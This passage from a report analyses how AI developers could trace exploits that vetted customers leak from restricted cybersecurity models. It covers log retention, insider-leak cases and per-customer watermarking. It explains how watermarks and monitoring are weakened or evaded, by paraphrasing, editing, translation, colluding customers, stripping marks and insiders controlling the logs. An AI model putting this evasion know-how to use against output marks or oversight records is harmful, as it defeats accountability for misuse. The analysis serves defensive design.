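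EFS and Private Safety Processing are good evidence that a developer can look for misuse without holding the content. They help much less when the developer wants to investigate a customer. Gogia said OpenAI's approach leaves the case with the customer and the alert with the vendor. He added that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record and that OpenAI never claimed it was.

### Protecting the logs that developers keep

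Customers who keep Anthropic's default rely on its internal controls, chiefly the short list of approved reviewers and the record of what those reviewers open. These controls deter curious employees and make them easier to catch, but they offer less protection against an intruder who takes over the storage system or a reviewer's account.

Eligible customers can add encryption keys they manage themselves. If the bank discovers a break-in, it can withdraw its key to make the stored text unreadable, though this won't protect any decrypted text the intruder has already copied. However, a bank could also withdraw its key to hide a leak.

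The risk also depends on who holds the log. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud provider. A bank that already stores its payment code with that provider adds less risk by leaving a log there than by sending the code to another company.

### When a court wants the logs

A court order can override a developer's promise to delete its logs. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The users were not parties to the lawsuit.

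OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September. The order had not affected customers with ChatGPT Enterprise or ZDR. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026.

A similar order would be more dangerous if it covered logs of a bank's security work. Removing names from a chat can protect the person who wrote it, but a bank's payment code would still contain its flaws without the bank's name, and may reveal whose it is. A court can limit who sees the log, but keeping it for months gives thieves more time to steal it, and creates more copies if the court requires disclosure.

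If the bank stores the log itself, a court can still order the bank to hand it over, but the bank would know of the demand and could contest it. If the developer holds only encrypted text and the bank holds the key, an order against the developer alone would not produce readable code. A court could also help an investigator by ordering a suspected bank to preserve its log, but the investigator would need grounds to suspect that bank before it deleted the records.

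Forrester also worried about government access, noting that Anthropic's 30-day window lines up with a White House executive order on AI. That order set up a voluntary framework for sharing models, not customers' prompts, with the government before release, so the match is weak evidence that officials can see the logs.

### Tracing one leaked exploit

Suppose a developer has approved 200 organizations, including a bank. On day 0, an analyst at the bank receives an exploit and sends a friend an unedited copy. On day 20, a security firm finds the copy on a hacked server and passes it to the developer.

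If the developer has retained all its logs, it can search them for the text without the bank's help or knowledge. A long exact match would link the exploit to the bank's account. The logs would also show when the bank received the text and which prompt produced it, but not who passed it on.

If each customer holds its own log, the developer has no text to search and may not know which customer to suspect. Its metadata might show that 150 of the 200 organizations used the model that day. It would have to ask all 150 to search their records, and the request might warn the leaker. An honest bank could find the exploit in its log and perhaps identify the analyst, which the developer could not have done alone. A bank that was itself responsible could say it had found nothing, or stall for ten days until the 30-day requirement ran out. If all 150 denied involvement, the developer could not tell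 which organization was lying, or whether the exploit had come from this model at all.

The monitoring software already reads the stored conversations, so the developer could solve part of this problem by having it search for the leaked file and report only which customer's log, if any, contains a match. The public descriptions of EFS and Private Safety Processing don't mention such a search. Customers might resist it because the same tool could be used to search their logs for anything else. They could limit that risk by requiring an outside party to approve each search. Keeping a hash of every answer would be simpler and would also identify the bank in this case, because the analyst didn't edit the file.

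Under plain ZDR, if the customer keeps no monitoring log, there may be no record to search. The developer could show that the bank's account was active on day 0, but so were 149 others. Only a log that the bank had chosen to keep could connect the exploit to the analyst. Such a log could also help an honest bank show that the exploit did not come from its account, though the developer would have to trust that the log was complete.

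## Cleared insiders who leaked despite vetting and audit trails

Some people with government clearances leak secrets even though governments check them far more thoroughly than AI developers check vetted users. An applicant for a US Top Secret clearance lists years of addresses, jobs, foreign contacts and debts. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the applicant. Cleared staff read Top Secret material on restricted networks inside guarded rooms. CVP mostly relies on customers' assurances that they have checked their staff, and the model's answers appear on the customers' own computers.

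Reality Winner and Jack Teixeira both held Top Secret clearances when they leaked American intelligence. Peter Williams, a senior manager at a company that builds hacking tools for governments, sold some of those tools to a Russian broker. Of the three, Williams most resembles a vetted user who passes on exploits that a model wrote.

### Reality Winner

Reality Winner worked for a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) facility in Georgia. *Statement from U.S. Attorney Bobby L. Christine Regarding Sentencing for Reality Winner* notes that she had signed multiple nondisclosure agreements. Garrick's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2017), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes how investigators found her. Around May 9, 2017, she printed a Top Secret report and carried it out of the building. A few days later, she mailed it to a news outlet, The Intercept,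 which contacted the NSA on May 30 and gave it a copy.

The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report. The agency examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. On June 3, four days after the outlet made contact, she confessed to the FBI. A judge later sentenced her to five years and three months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*. At the time, this was the longest sentence for leaking national defense information to the media.

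The audit trail helped only after the leak. Winner admitted that she had not needed the report for her work, but the affidavit gives no sign that anyone questioned the print job before the outlet made contact three weeks later. Software that compared each print job with the employee's duties might have flagged hers, probably along with many legitimate ones.

The emails were also weaker evidence than they sound. BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* reported that they consisted of a request for a podcast transcript and a confirmation. If one in 20 employees had emailed the outlet for some innocent reason, the chance that a group of six innocent people included at least one of them would be about 26%. Winner's confession removed the doubt that the emails alone would have left.

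Investigators also had help that an AI developer could seldom expect, because a criminal who buys an exploit has no reason to send the developer a copy. Here, a reporter gave the agency a copy and told another contractor that the envelope had an Augusta postmark, which the contractor reported to the agency. The published pages also had tiny yellow dots, which many color printers add to record their serial number and the time. The affidavit does not mention the dots, and according to Fortune (2017), the traces on work computers were a far bigger giveaway.

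### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira leaked for about 14 months, although colleagues noticed him reading intelligence he did not need. He was a computer technician at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts and had access to a Top Secret network so he could maintain it. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), he passed his background check in June 2021, and the FBI believed he began posting classified information on Discord as early as February 2022. At first he posted paragraphs he had rewritten. He reportedly worried that someone would catch him copying text at work, and around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents he had taken home.

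The Inspector General describes four occasions on which people in his unit had reason to be suspicious:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody put it in writing.
- On September 15, a colleague saw him copying something from an intelligence product onto a sticky note. He was told to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it.
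- On October 25, he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with information he should not have had. He received an order to stop his research.
- On January 30, 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again.

The unit wrote memos about the last three incidents, but security officials never received them. After the fourth incident, the officials got only a heavily softened account. The Inspector General concluded that three people who understood their duty to report him had intentionally failed to do so. Unit members feared that security officials might "overreact". An organization with CVP access could have the same problem. If colleagues expect the whole team to lose access over one report, they may prefer to handle the matter quietly.

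Full reporting would probably have shortened the leak by several months, according to the Inspector General. The September incident took place seven months before his arrest, so a prompt investigation could have prevented the photographs, but not the posts from the seven months before the incident.

Other controls also failed. The background check had turned up some negative information, but the officials who granted the clearance did not share it with his unit, which might have acted sooner if they had. Night-shift staff could spend hours alone, and nobody monitored what they printed, so his unit had no record like the one that narrowed the search for Winner. Many people also believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything on the network. A CVP seat creates a similar temptation, because a tester can ask about software she has no reason to examine, and Anthropic relies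 on the customer to keep her to approved tests.

The FBI identified Teixeira only after the documents had spread beyond his chat group. Discord's billing records linked the account to him, and a government log showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents. The FBI arrested him on April 13, 2023. He pleaded guilty to six counts, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison for leaking hundreds of pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. The judge noted that he had done this despite extensive training and warnings about the penalties, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*. The Air National Guard took action against 15 others for dereliction of duty, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit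 "failed"*.

### Peter Williams

Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defense contractor L3Harris that develops exploits and spyware. He had reportedly worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency previously. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Over three years he had stolen at least eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies.

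According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed several written contracts with a Russian broker that openly resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. The broker paid him in cryptocurrency for the components and promised further payments for support. Prosecutors put the price at up to $4 million, and he reportedly received about $1.3 million. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, and other property.

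Trenchant kept its tools on a restricted network with multi-factor login. The technology news site TechCrunch, which reviewed court documents, reported that Williams had "super-user" rights, which let him see the tools as well as the network's activity and logs. He took the components out on an external drive. The login controls could not stop him because he was authorized to use the network, and he could see much of what the company's monitoring recorded. When the Justice Department announced the sentence, it did not explain how the FBI had identified him or what part the logs had played.

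The company did suspect a leak, but Williams himself ran the investigation, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. In early 2025 he fired a researcher on suspicion of leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser. The researcher, whom TechCrunch called Jay Gibson, said he had been made a scapegoat. Gibson worked on exploits for Apple's iOS, and Trenchant strictly separated the teams. He and three former colleagues told TechCrunch that he had no access to the Chrome tools, according to *Apple alerts exploit developer that his iPhone was targeted with government spyware*, a forum post quoting the article.

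If they are right, a simple check of who could open the Chrome files should have cleared Gibson. In the Winner case, a similar check narrowed the suspects to people who had printed the document. Trenchant's evidence against Gibson is not public, and the company may have had another reason to suspect him. Williams may have blamed him deliberately or just found the suspicion convenient. Gibson lost his job, and the company investigated the wrong person while the man responsible still had access.

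This case matters for customer-held logs because, under EFS, a customer's security team reviews the alerts about its own users, and the head of that team may be the leaker. A customer could reduce this risk by assigning the review to two people who report to different managers, with at least one reviewer having no access to the restricted model. A small testing firm may not have two such people. In serious cases, before the customer punishes anyone, the developer could require an outside investigator and ask for evidence that the accused had received the leaked file.

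### How well insider-threat programs work

Organizations that handle secrets often run insider-threat programs, which combine computer monitoring with reports from colleagues, managers and security staff. The Air Force has a central hub for this. An airman with a concern is supposed to report it to the local security office, which passes it to a liaison at a higher command, who files a report with the hub. In Teixeira's case, the most useful details stayed in his squadron, so the hub had little chance to act on them.

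Air Force inspectors also held group sessions with 199 members of Teixeira's wing, and 80% thought their security training was ineffective. Members described following one another through secure doors and trusting coworkers with information without checking whether they needed it. The sessions followed Teixeira's arrest, when everyone had a reason to criticize the system, and they measured opinions about security, not how many leaks it prevented.

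Tests of monitoring software give exact detection rates, but many use simulated data because companies seldom share records of real leakers. In one widely used dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, 70 of 1,000 simulated employees are malicious. Software that flagged 80% of leakers and 1% of everyone else would be right in about 86% of its alerts on this dataset. With ten leakers among 10,000 people, as in the earlier usage-monitoring example, the same software would be right in only about 7%. A high score on simulated data may therefore be a poor guide to how many honest employees the software would wrongly flag.

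Testers can also insert staged leaks into a real company's records. This makes the background activity realistic, but the test measures only whether the software catches the kinds of leaks the testers thought of.

Predicting who will leak is hard. Defense Department researchers have compiled more than 200 cases of espionage by Americans since 1947, and studies of such cases often find that the spies had money trouble, grievances or a personal crisis. But many loyal employees have the same problems. Without a comparison group of cleared colleagues who never leaked, researchers cannot tell how much each problem raises the risk.

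### Why known leaks are a biased sample

The Winner, Teixeira and Williams cases are known only because someone discovered the leaks and traced them, so known cases make tracing look more successful than it is. Suppose there are 100 leakers, of whom 20 are careless and 80 are careful. If investigators catch 90% of the careless leakers and 5% of the careful ones, the court records will contain 18 careless leakers and four careful ones. Anyone who studied only those 22 would conclude that about four in five leakers are careless, when the true share is one in five. They would also find that investigators had caught every leaker in their sample, when 78 of the 100 remained unknown.

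Leaks to the public are easier to detect than secret sales, which adds to the bias. The Intercept contacted the government about Winner's document, and Teixeira's photographs spread across the internet. But someone who buys an exploit wants to keep it secret, because the software's maker will fix the flaw after learning about it. Williams worked with such a buyer and went three years without being caught. Others like him may never have come under suspicion. Prosecutors may also avoid some trials because the evidence would expose more secrets.

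These cases cannot provide a leak rate either, because nobody knows how many cleared people leaked without being caught. They also do not show how effective vetting is. Three leakers passed vetting or held jobs that require great trust, so it does not stop everyone, but it may have kept out many people who would have leaked. Measuring that would require giving secrets to some applicants who failed the checks and watching what they did, which no government would agree to.

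### How AI programs compare

| | US classified work | CVP and Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | About four million people with clearances, most of whom can read only part of the material | Up to 75 users per organization for CVP Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, with no default cap for Defense Access |
| Checks on staff | Government investigation of each person | Developer checks the applicant, while an organization mostly vouches for its own staff |
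| Workplace | Guarded rooms and restricted networks for the most sensitive material | The customer's own premises and computers, or an individual's home |
| Penalties | Up to ten years in prison per count under the law used against Winner | Loss of access and possible contract claims, plus prosecution if the leak breaks a criminal law |
| What users receive | Documents that many people can open | Answers written for one account |

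The largest weakness of AI access programs is how little the developer knows about each user. Checks like those on Teixeira would give the developer a chance to notice warning signs, though officials noticed some in his case and approved him anyway. The lack of controlled rooms matters less than it appears, because all three leakers took material out of secure workplaces, although guarded rooms may have deterred others who were never identified.

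A more important difference is whether the user has colleagues who might notice misuse. People in Teixeira's unit saw what he was doing months before the FBI did. Members of a bank's red team could also notice a colleague's misuse early, and could report it if they had someone outside the team to tell. An individual with Defense Access may work alone, with nobody to notice that she has started asking about software unrelated to her job.

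AI programs have an advantage because a vetted user has to request each exploit, whereas Teixeira could browse a large store of intelligence written by other people and Williams could take tools that several teams had built. If the developer keeps the text, it can trace an unedited copy to one account rather than to six people who printed the same report. Williams's control over the logs would also have been less useful if the developer had held the records, because a customer's administrator cannot edit those.

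An AI developer can also limit the damage if it learns of a leak early. A software maker can patch the flaw that an exploit uses, whereas intelligence about troop positions can't be taken back once an enemy has read it. Patching in Williams's case would have required someone to find out which components he had sold while his buyers were still using them.

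## Watermarking outputs for each customer

A watermark can show that a model wrote a text or identify the customer it was written for, and only the second kind can trace a leak. Unlike a search of stored outputs, this method doesn't require the developer to keep the text. The developer keeps the secret keys that produce the watermarks and tests a leaked file against each one, so it could trace a file 90 days after deleting the original, or a file from a customer with zero data retention (ZDR).

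Claude's text already carries a general watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company added it to comply with the European Union's AI Act and that it identifies no person, organization or chat. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the restricted models Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among the marked models. If a report leaks from a bank's red team, the mark could show that Claude probably helped to write it, but reports for every other customer carry the same mark. To add per-customer marks, Anthropic would have to withdraw its promise that nobody can trace the watermark to an organization. In August 2026, OpenAI did not list text among the formats it marks, according to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*.

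### How the green-list method works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide a pattern in these choices:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to get a number.
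2. It uses the number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, each list has half the tokens.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token as usual, but now picks green ones more often.

The lists change at every step, so the method doesn't favor any particular word throughout a text. If "flaw" and "weakness" fit a sentence equally well, the bonus often determines which one the model picks. After "Barack", the token "Obama" scores so far above the rest that the bonus makes almost no difference.

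To test a text, the developer uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the prompt. In text written without the key, about half the tokens are green by chance. If G of the T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = 2(G − T/2) / √T

which measures how many standard deviations the count is above chance. A 200-token text with 150 green tokens has a z of about 7. Unmarked text exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000. In a test on 200-token passages, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of the marked texts at that threshold. Most of the misses were texts in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reciting something it had memorized.

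Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It chooses between suitable words using the key and the preceding words instead of the usual random number, without adding a bonus to any word. The detector still checks whether the words fit the key better than chance would explain.

### Naming one customer among thousands

The simplest way to identify a customer is to give each one a separate key. The developer then tests a leaked file with every key, but each test adds to the risk that an innocent customer matches by chance. If there are 10,000 customers and the developer wants a false accusation rate of at most one in a million for each file, each test can have a false positive rate of at most one in 10 billion (a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰), which requires a z-score of about 6.4 instead of 4.

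The amount of text needed depends mostly on the share of green tokens. The table shows the length at which an average file just reaches the threshold. About half of files that long would fall short, so the last column gives the length at which 95% would reach it.

| Share of green tokens | Tokens for an average file to reach z = 6.4 | Tokens for 95% of files to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 160 | 240 |
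| 65% | 450 | 700 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 55% | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The number of customers matters much less. If a text is 75% green, the test would need about 160 tokens with 10,000 customers and about 130 with 200. If the developer gave a separate key to 75 users at each of the 10,000 organizations, the test would still need only about 200 tokens. The false accusation rate applies to each file tested, so a developer that tested 10,000 unrelated files would have about a 1% chance of accusing at least one innocent customer.

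The other way is to encode a customer number in bits. Fourteen bits give 16,384 combinations, enough for 10,000 customers. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a scheme with two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. Text for customer 417 would carry the marks of 14 of the 28 keys, and the developer would learn the number by checking which 14 were present. *SAEMark* (2025) summarizes another scheme, by Qu and colleagues, that divides the customer's number into segments and assigns each token to one of them. The segment's value determines which tokens are green.

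Encoding the customer's number in the watermark saves time when there are many users. Cohen and colleagues considered separate keys too slow for ChatGPT, which reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. But checking a 4,000-token file against 10,000 keys takes only 40 million token checks, which a computer can do quickly. Separate keys are also less likely to implicate an innocent customer. If the developer misreads the last bit of 417, it gets 416, which is another customer's number unless the scheme spaces the numbers out so that most misreadings match nobody. A damaged mark made with a separate key usually matches no customer. For a program with a few thousand vetted customers, separate keys are probably the better choice.

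Research on marks that carry a message is less mature than research on general marks. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026) says most existing methods can show only whether an AI wrote a text, and describes the message-carrying ones as limited and mostly improvised extensions of those. It also gives two constructions that reach the theoretical limit on how well such marks can work under a strict cap on false alarms. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) makes another theoretical advance by designing a hidden mark for newer models that don't write strictly one token after another.

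### Why code leaves little room for a mark

Watermarking works only where the model could have written something else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line of code that sums a list of numbers. After the first few characters, the rest of the line is nearly fixed, and a human programmer would write much the same thing. Forcing the model to choose a green token could break the program.

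Anthropic therefore applies less of its watermark to code than to most other text. The mark can still appear where the choice of word is arbitrary, such as in comments, but someone can delete those without changing how the program runs. The legal pressure to do better is also weak, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, according to Search Engine Journal.

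If 55% of an exploit's tokens are green, the developer needs about 4,000 tokens to identify the customer. That is about 400 lines of code at roughly ten tokens a line, and many exploits are much shorter. For a written report on the same flaw, a single page might be enough. Per-customer watermarks therefore work better for tracing reports than for tracing exploits, which the developer would most want to trace.

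The developer can improve the odds of detecting the watermark by ignoring tokens where the model had no real choice. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes SWEET, which marks and counts only the remaining tokens. Suppose the model has a choice at one token in five, and 75% of those tokens are green, while the rest are green half the time. Then 55% of all the tokens are green, and a test on every token needs about 4,000 tokens. A test on only the tokens with a choice needs 160, which a program of about 800 tokens would contain. But the developer has to work out where the model had a choice. That usually means running a language model on the leaked code, and the result may be wrong if the original prompt is missing.

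Code also repeats token sequences, which can produce false accusations. If one pair of tokens happens to be green under an innocent customer's key and appears 50 times, a simple count treats it as 50 pieces of evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence once. This makes the test fairer but leaves even fewer tokens to count.

### Editing, translation and rewriting

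Small edits weaken a mark without removing it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text from a strict version of their method, in which the model never picks a red token. An attacker who knows the key changes 200 tokens to do the most damage. Each change can turn two tokens red: the replacement and the token after it, whose red list depends on the replacement. That leaves 600 green tokens and a z of about 6.3, which is overwhelming evidence of the watermark but just short of the 6.4 needed to name one customer among 10,000. An attacker without the key would turn only about 200 tokens red, for a z of about 19.

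A more realistic watermark tolerates less editing. A 500-token report that is 75% green has a z-score of about 11. If editing disturbs half the tokens, the green share falls to about 62% and the z-score to 5.6. The developer could still tell that its model had helped write the report, but could no longer reliably identify the customer.

Each list can also depend on several preceding tokens instead of one, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes. This makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out, but changing one token also disturbs more of the tokens after it. With a window of four tokens, a single change can affect the changed token and the four after it.

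Heavier rewriting does much more damage. Krishna and colleagues, who proposed searching stored outputs, built a paraphrasing model to test AI detectors, and its rewrites evaded several of them, including a watermark detector. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word, and lists translation and heavy paraphrasing among the reasons a detector may find nothing. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, researchers have also shown that marks of this kind can sometimes be forged. A watermark also can't reveal a leak if an analyst tells a friend where a flaw is without sharing any of the model's text.

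A per-customer watermark is most likely to catch someone who forwards a long report without changing it much. If the developer had kept a hash of the report, that would also detect an exact copy, but the watermark survives moderate editing and can identify an excerpt.

### When customers combine their copies

Collusion means that several customers compare or mix their marked copies so that the mark identifies none of them. Cryptographers first studied this for copies of the same product, such as a film that a studio sends to several reviewers. The studio hides a 0 or a 1 in each of many scenes, giving each reviewer's copy a different sequence of digits. Two reviewers who compare copies can find the scenes that differ and choose either version of each. In the 1990s, Dan Boneh and James Shaw assumed that colluders cannot change digits that are the same in all their copies, because they cannot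 find them. Cryptographers call this the marking assumption.

*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) prints a small Boneh-Shaw code for four customers. It has nine digits in three blocks:

| Customer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The distributor secretly shuffles the nine positions before hiding the digits. Suppose customers 1 and 3 collude. Their copies differ in six positions, but they can't tell which of the six belong to block 1 and which to block 2 without the copy of customer 2, the only customer whose digits differ between those blocks. If they put in 1s at random, some will probably land in block 1, where only customer 1 has any, and expose him. If they use only 0s, they reproduce customer 3's copy.

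The colluders could frame customer 2 only by luck, by putting 1s throughout block 2 and none in block 1. If they choose three of the six positions at random, the chance of this is one in 20. With 20 digits in each block, the chance falls to about one in 138 billion, but a code for 10,000 customers would then need nearly 200,000 digits. Boneh and Shaw found shorter but still impractical codes for large groups. They also proved that no binary code can completely rule out false accusations once two customers collude, as *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) notes.

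In 2003 Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code. For each position, the distributor draws a secret probability, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each customer a 1 with that probability. To trace a leaked copy, the distributor scores every customer on how well their digits match it, giving more weight to matches on rare digits. An innocent customer's score stays near zero because the matches and mismatches roughly cancel out. At least one colluder's score keeps growing as more digits are compared, because the leaked digits came from the colluders' copies.

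*PSUM* (2017) gives the length of Tardos's original code as 100c² log(1/ε), where c is the largest number of colluders it can handle and ε sets the allowed error. For five colluders and an ε of 10⁻¹⁰, that is about 60,000 bits. Later researchers showed that the constant of 100 was much larger than necessary. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues cut the length to about a fifth for typical error rates. A newer formula in *The Blob* (2020) gives about 2,800 bits for five colluders among 10,000 customers and a false accusation rate of one in a million. But the length still grows with the square of the number of colluders, and Tardos proved that this growth is unavoidable.

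Even 2,800 bits are more than most leaked files could carry. If the developer needed ten tokens to read each bit, the file would need 28,000 tokens. The marking assumption also fails for text, because anyone can reword a sentence without knowing where the mark is. Codes can allow for erased digits, but if colluders can erase half of them, the code must be four times as long.

Collusion is less of a problem if each customer has a separate key. Suppose five customers each contribute a fifth of a report, and each part is 75% green under that customer's key. Across the whole report, only 55% of tokens are green under any one key, so the developer would need about 4,000 tokens instead of 160 to identify any of the customers. That is 25 times as much text, because the amount needed grows with the square of the group's size, as it does in Tardos's code. The developer could need less text by testing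 each passage separately. Mixing the copies word by word would weaken the watermark more than joining whole passages, because it would break the token sequences that determine the green lists.

### What can be proved about users who ask many questions

Cohen and colleagues found that earlier proofs about watermarks covered only one text generated from one prompt. Users ask for a draft, request changes and combine parts of several answers. The bank's analyst might get an exploit over 30 exchanges, and those proofs would not guarantee that the finished file still carried a mark.

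Up to a chosen number of users may collude, send any prompts they like and adapt each one to earlier answers. If the final text still resembles enough of the model's output, the tracing method provably identifies at least one of them and nobody else, except with negligible probability. It cannot guarantee identifying more than one, because the others may have contributed nothing to the text.

The proof measures the required amount of text in blocks, which are stretches where the model had enough freedom of choice. One block is enough to show that the model wrote a text. The number needed to identify a user grows slowly with the number of users but quickly with the number of colluders. Under the proof's formula, going from 1,000 users to a million doubles the number of blocks needed, while going from two colluders to four multiplies it by 16.

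The guarantee doesn't help with a short exploit, which may not contain enough blocks, or with a complete rewrite, which no longer resembles the original blocks. Cohen and colleagues also warn that the code they use to handle collusion has "very large constants", so the required length could be impractical. Their main result requires an underlying watermark that nobody without the key can feasibly detect. They cite proofs that a determined attacker with enough resources can defeat strong watermarks, but argue that marks are still useful because they make misuse harder.

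### Models trained on marked answers

A new model distilled from watermarked answers can learn some of the same preferences and reproduce a faint version of the mark. Sander and colleagues (2024) call this trace "radioactivity" and found that it can reveal training on marked answers even when they are a small part of the training text.

A faint watermark is more useful in a suspect model than in a leaked file, because the developer can generate as much text as it needs from the model. If the model picks green tokens 51% of the time, reaching a z of 6.4 takes about 100,000 tokens. A model can produce that much text in a few hours, while no leaked exploit is that long. The developer has to use varied prompts because repeated phrases add no new evidence.

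A watermark shared by all customers can work better than per-customer ones for detecting distillation. Anthropic alleged that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to collect Claude's answers. If each account had its own key, each mark would appear in about one answer in 25,000 and leave almost no trace in the new model. A shared mark would appear in every answer, so Anthropic could detect that someone had trained on Claude's output, but it would then have to find the accounts in its logs. It could put both kinds of mark in each answer, though each would leave fewer free word choices for the other.

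### Mistral's leaked model

Around January 28, 2024, an anonymous user called "Miqu Dev" posted a capable language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People soon suspected that it came from the French developer Mistral. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this a few days later. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Quantizing a model rounds its numbers so that it runs on cheaper computers.

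The watermark may have helped Mistral quickly trace the leak to one customer's employee, but Mensch didn't say that it had identified the customer, or even that each customer's copy had a different mark. The employee may have confessed, or the customer may have reported the leak. Mistral also could not get the model back. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

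The mark was also in a copy of the model, not in text the model had written. A model contains billions of numbers in which to hide a mark, and an investigator with the file can run it as often as necessary. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to models that send each token through a few of their many specialized parts. In each licensee's copy, certain triggers activate a different pattern of parts. The method uses Tardos-style codes to resist licensees who average their copies together. In tests, it identified the licensee with up to 100% accuracy when the investigator could look inside the model, and at least 98.8% when the investigator could see only its outputs.

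An accuracy of 98.8% may be too low to justify accusing a licensee. If every error were a match to an innocent licensee, about one accusation in 83 would be false, far more than one in a million. The errors might instead be failures to identify anyone, which would be much less harmful. CVP and Daybreak avoid this type of leak because customers never receive a copy of the model.

### Cobalt Strike's license marks

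Cobalt Strike is a commercial penetration-testing tool that criminals also use. Its maker, Fortra, screens buyers much as AI developers screen applicants for restricted access. According to Fortra's *License Authorization Files*, the tool embeds a customer number, linked to the license, in the attack programs it generates. If one of these programs turns up in a real attack, the number should identify the customer.

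In practice, pirates often replace or remove the marks that identify a customer's copy. *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* (Hu, 2022) describes more than 128,000 beacons that the security company NCC Group collected from over 24,000 servers. Each installation should have had its own number, but pirates usually replaced it with a fixed one in cracked copies. *1768.py Version 0.0.7* (Stevens, 2021) likewise reported that the same numbers kept recurring in malicious copies. Hu also found what was probably a second, hidden mark in a text file that came with the software. Some pirated copies lacked that mark too, which suggests that the pirates had noticed it.

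Even an unaltered watermark may point to the wrong party. Hu reports that the ransomware group Conti spent $60,000 to get a valid copy of Cobalt Strike. The watermark in that copy would identify the licensee, who might be a front company, a customer who resold the software or the victim of a theft. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* says watermarks are limited as evidence because they are easy to fake and leaked copies are widespread.

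Defenders instead use the marks to recognize attacks and group them, because a number that recurs in cracked copies is a sign that a program belongs to a criminal and not to an authorized tester. Fortra later reported an 80% fall in malicious use of Cobalt Strike. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes how Fortra, Microsoft and law enforcement shut down servers and seized domain names, which they could do without knowing which customer a copy had come from.

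A statistical watermark would be harder to alter than Cobalt Strike's number, which sits in one place where anyone can overwrite it. The watermark is spread through the text, and a customer's mark is hard to forge without that customer's key. But secrecy offers only limited protection. Pirates with many copies of Cobalt Strike to study found even its hidden mark, and a vetted customer can collect thousands of a model's answers to study.

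### From a mark to a culprit

An investigator can conclude from a watermark that a customer's user leaked a file only after establishing that the mark survived, that it identifies the right customer, that one of that customer's users was the source, and that the user leaked the file rather than having it stolen.

The mark may not survive if the file is short, consists mostly of code or has been heavily edited. This lets leakers go unidentified but doesn't usually implicate innocent customers. A developer must not treat a missing mark as proof that the file came from elsewhere.

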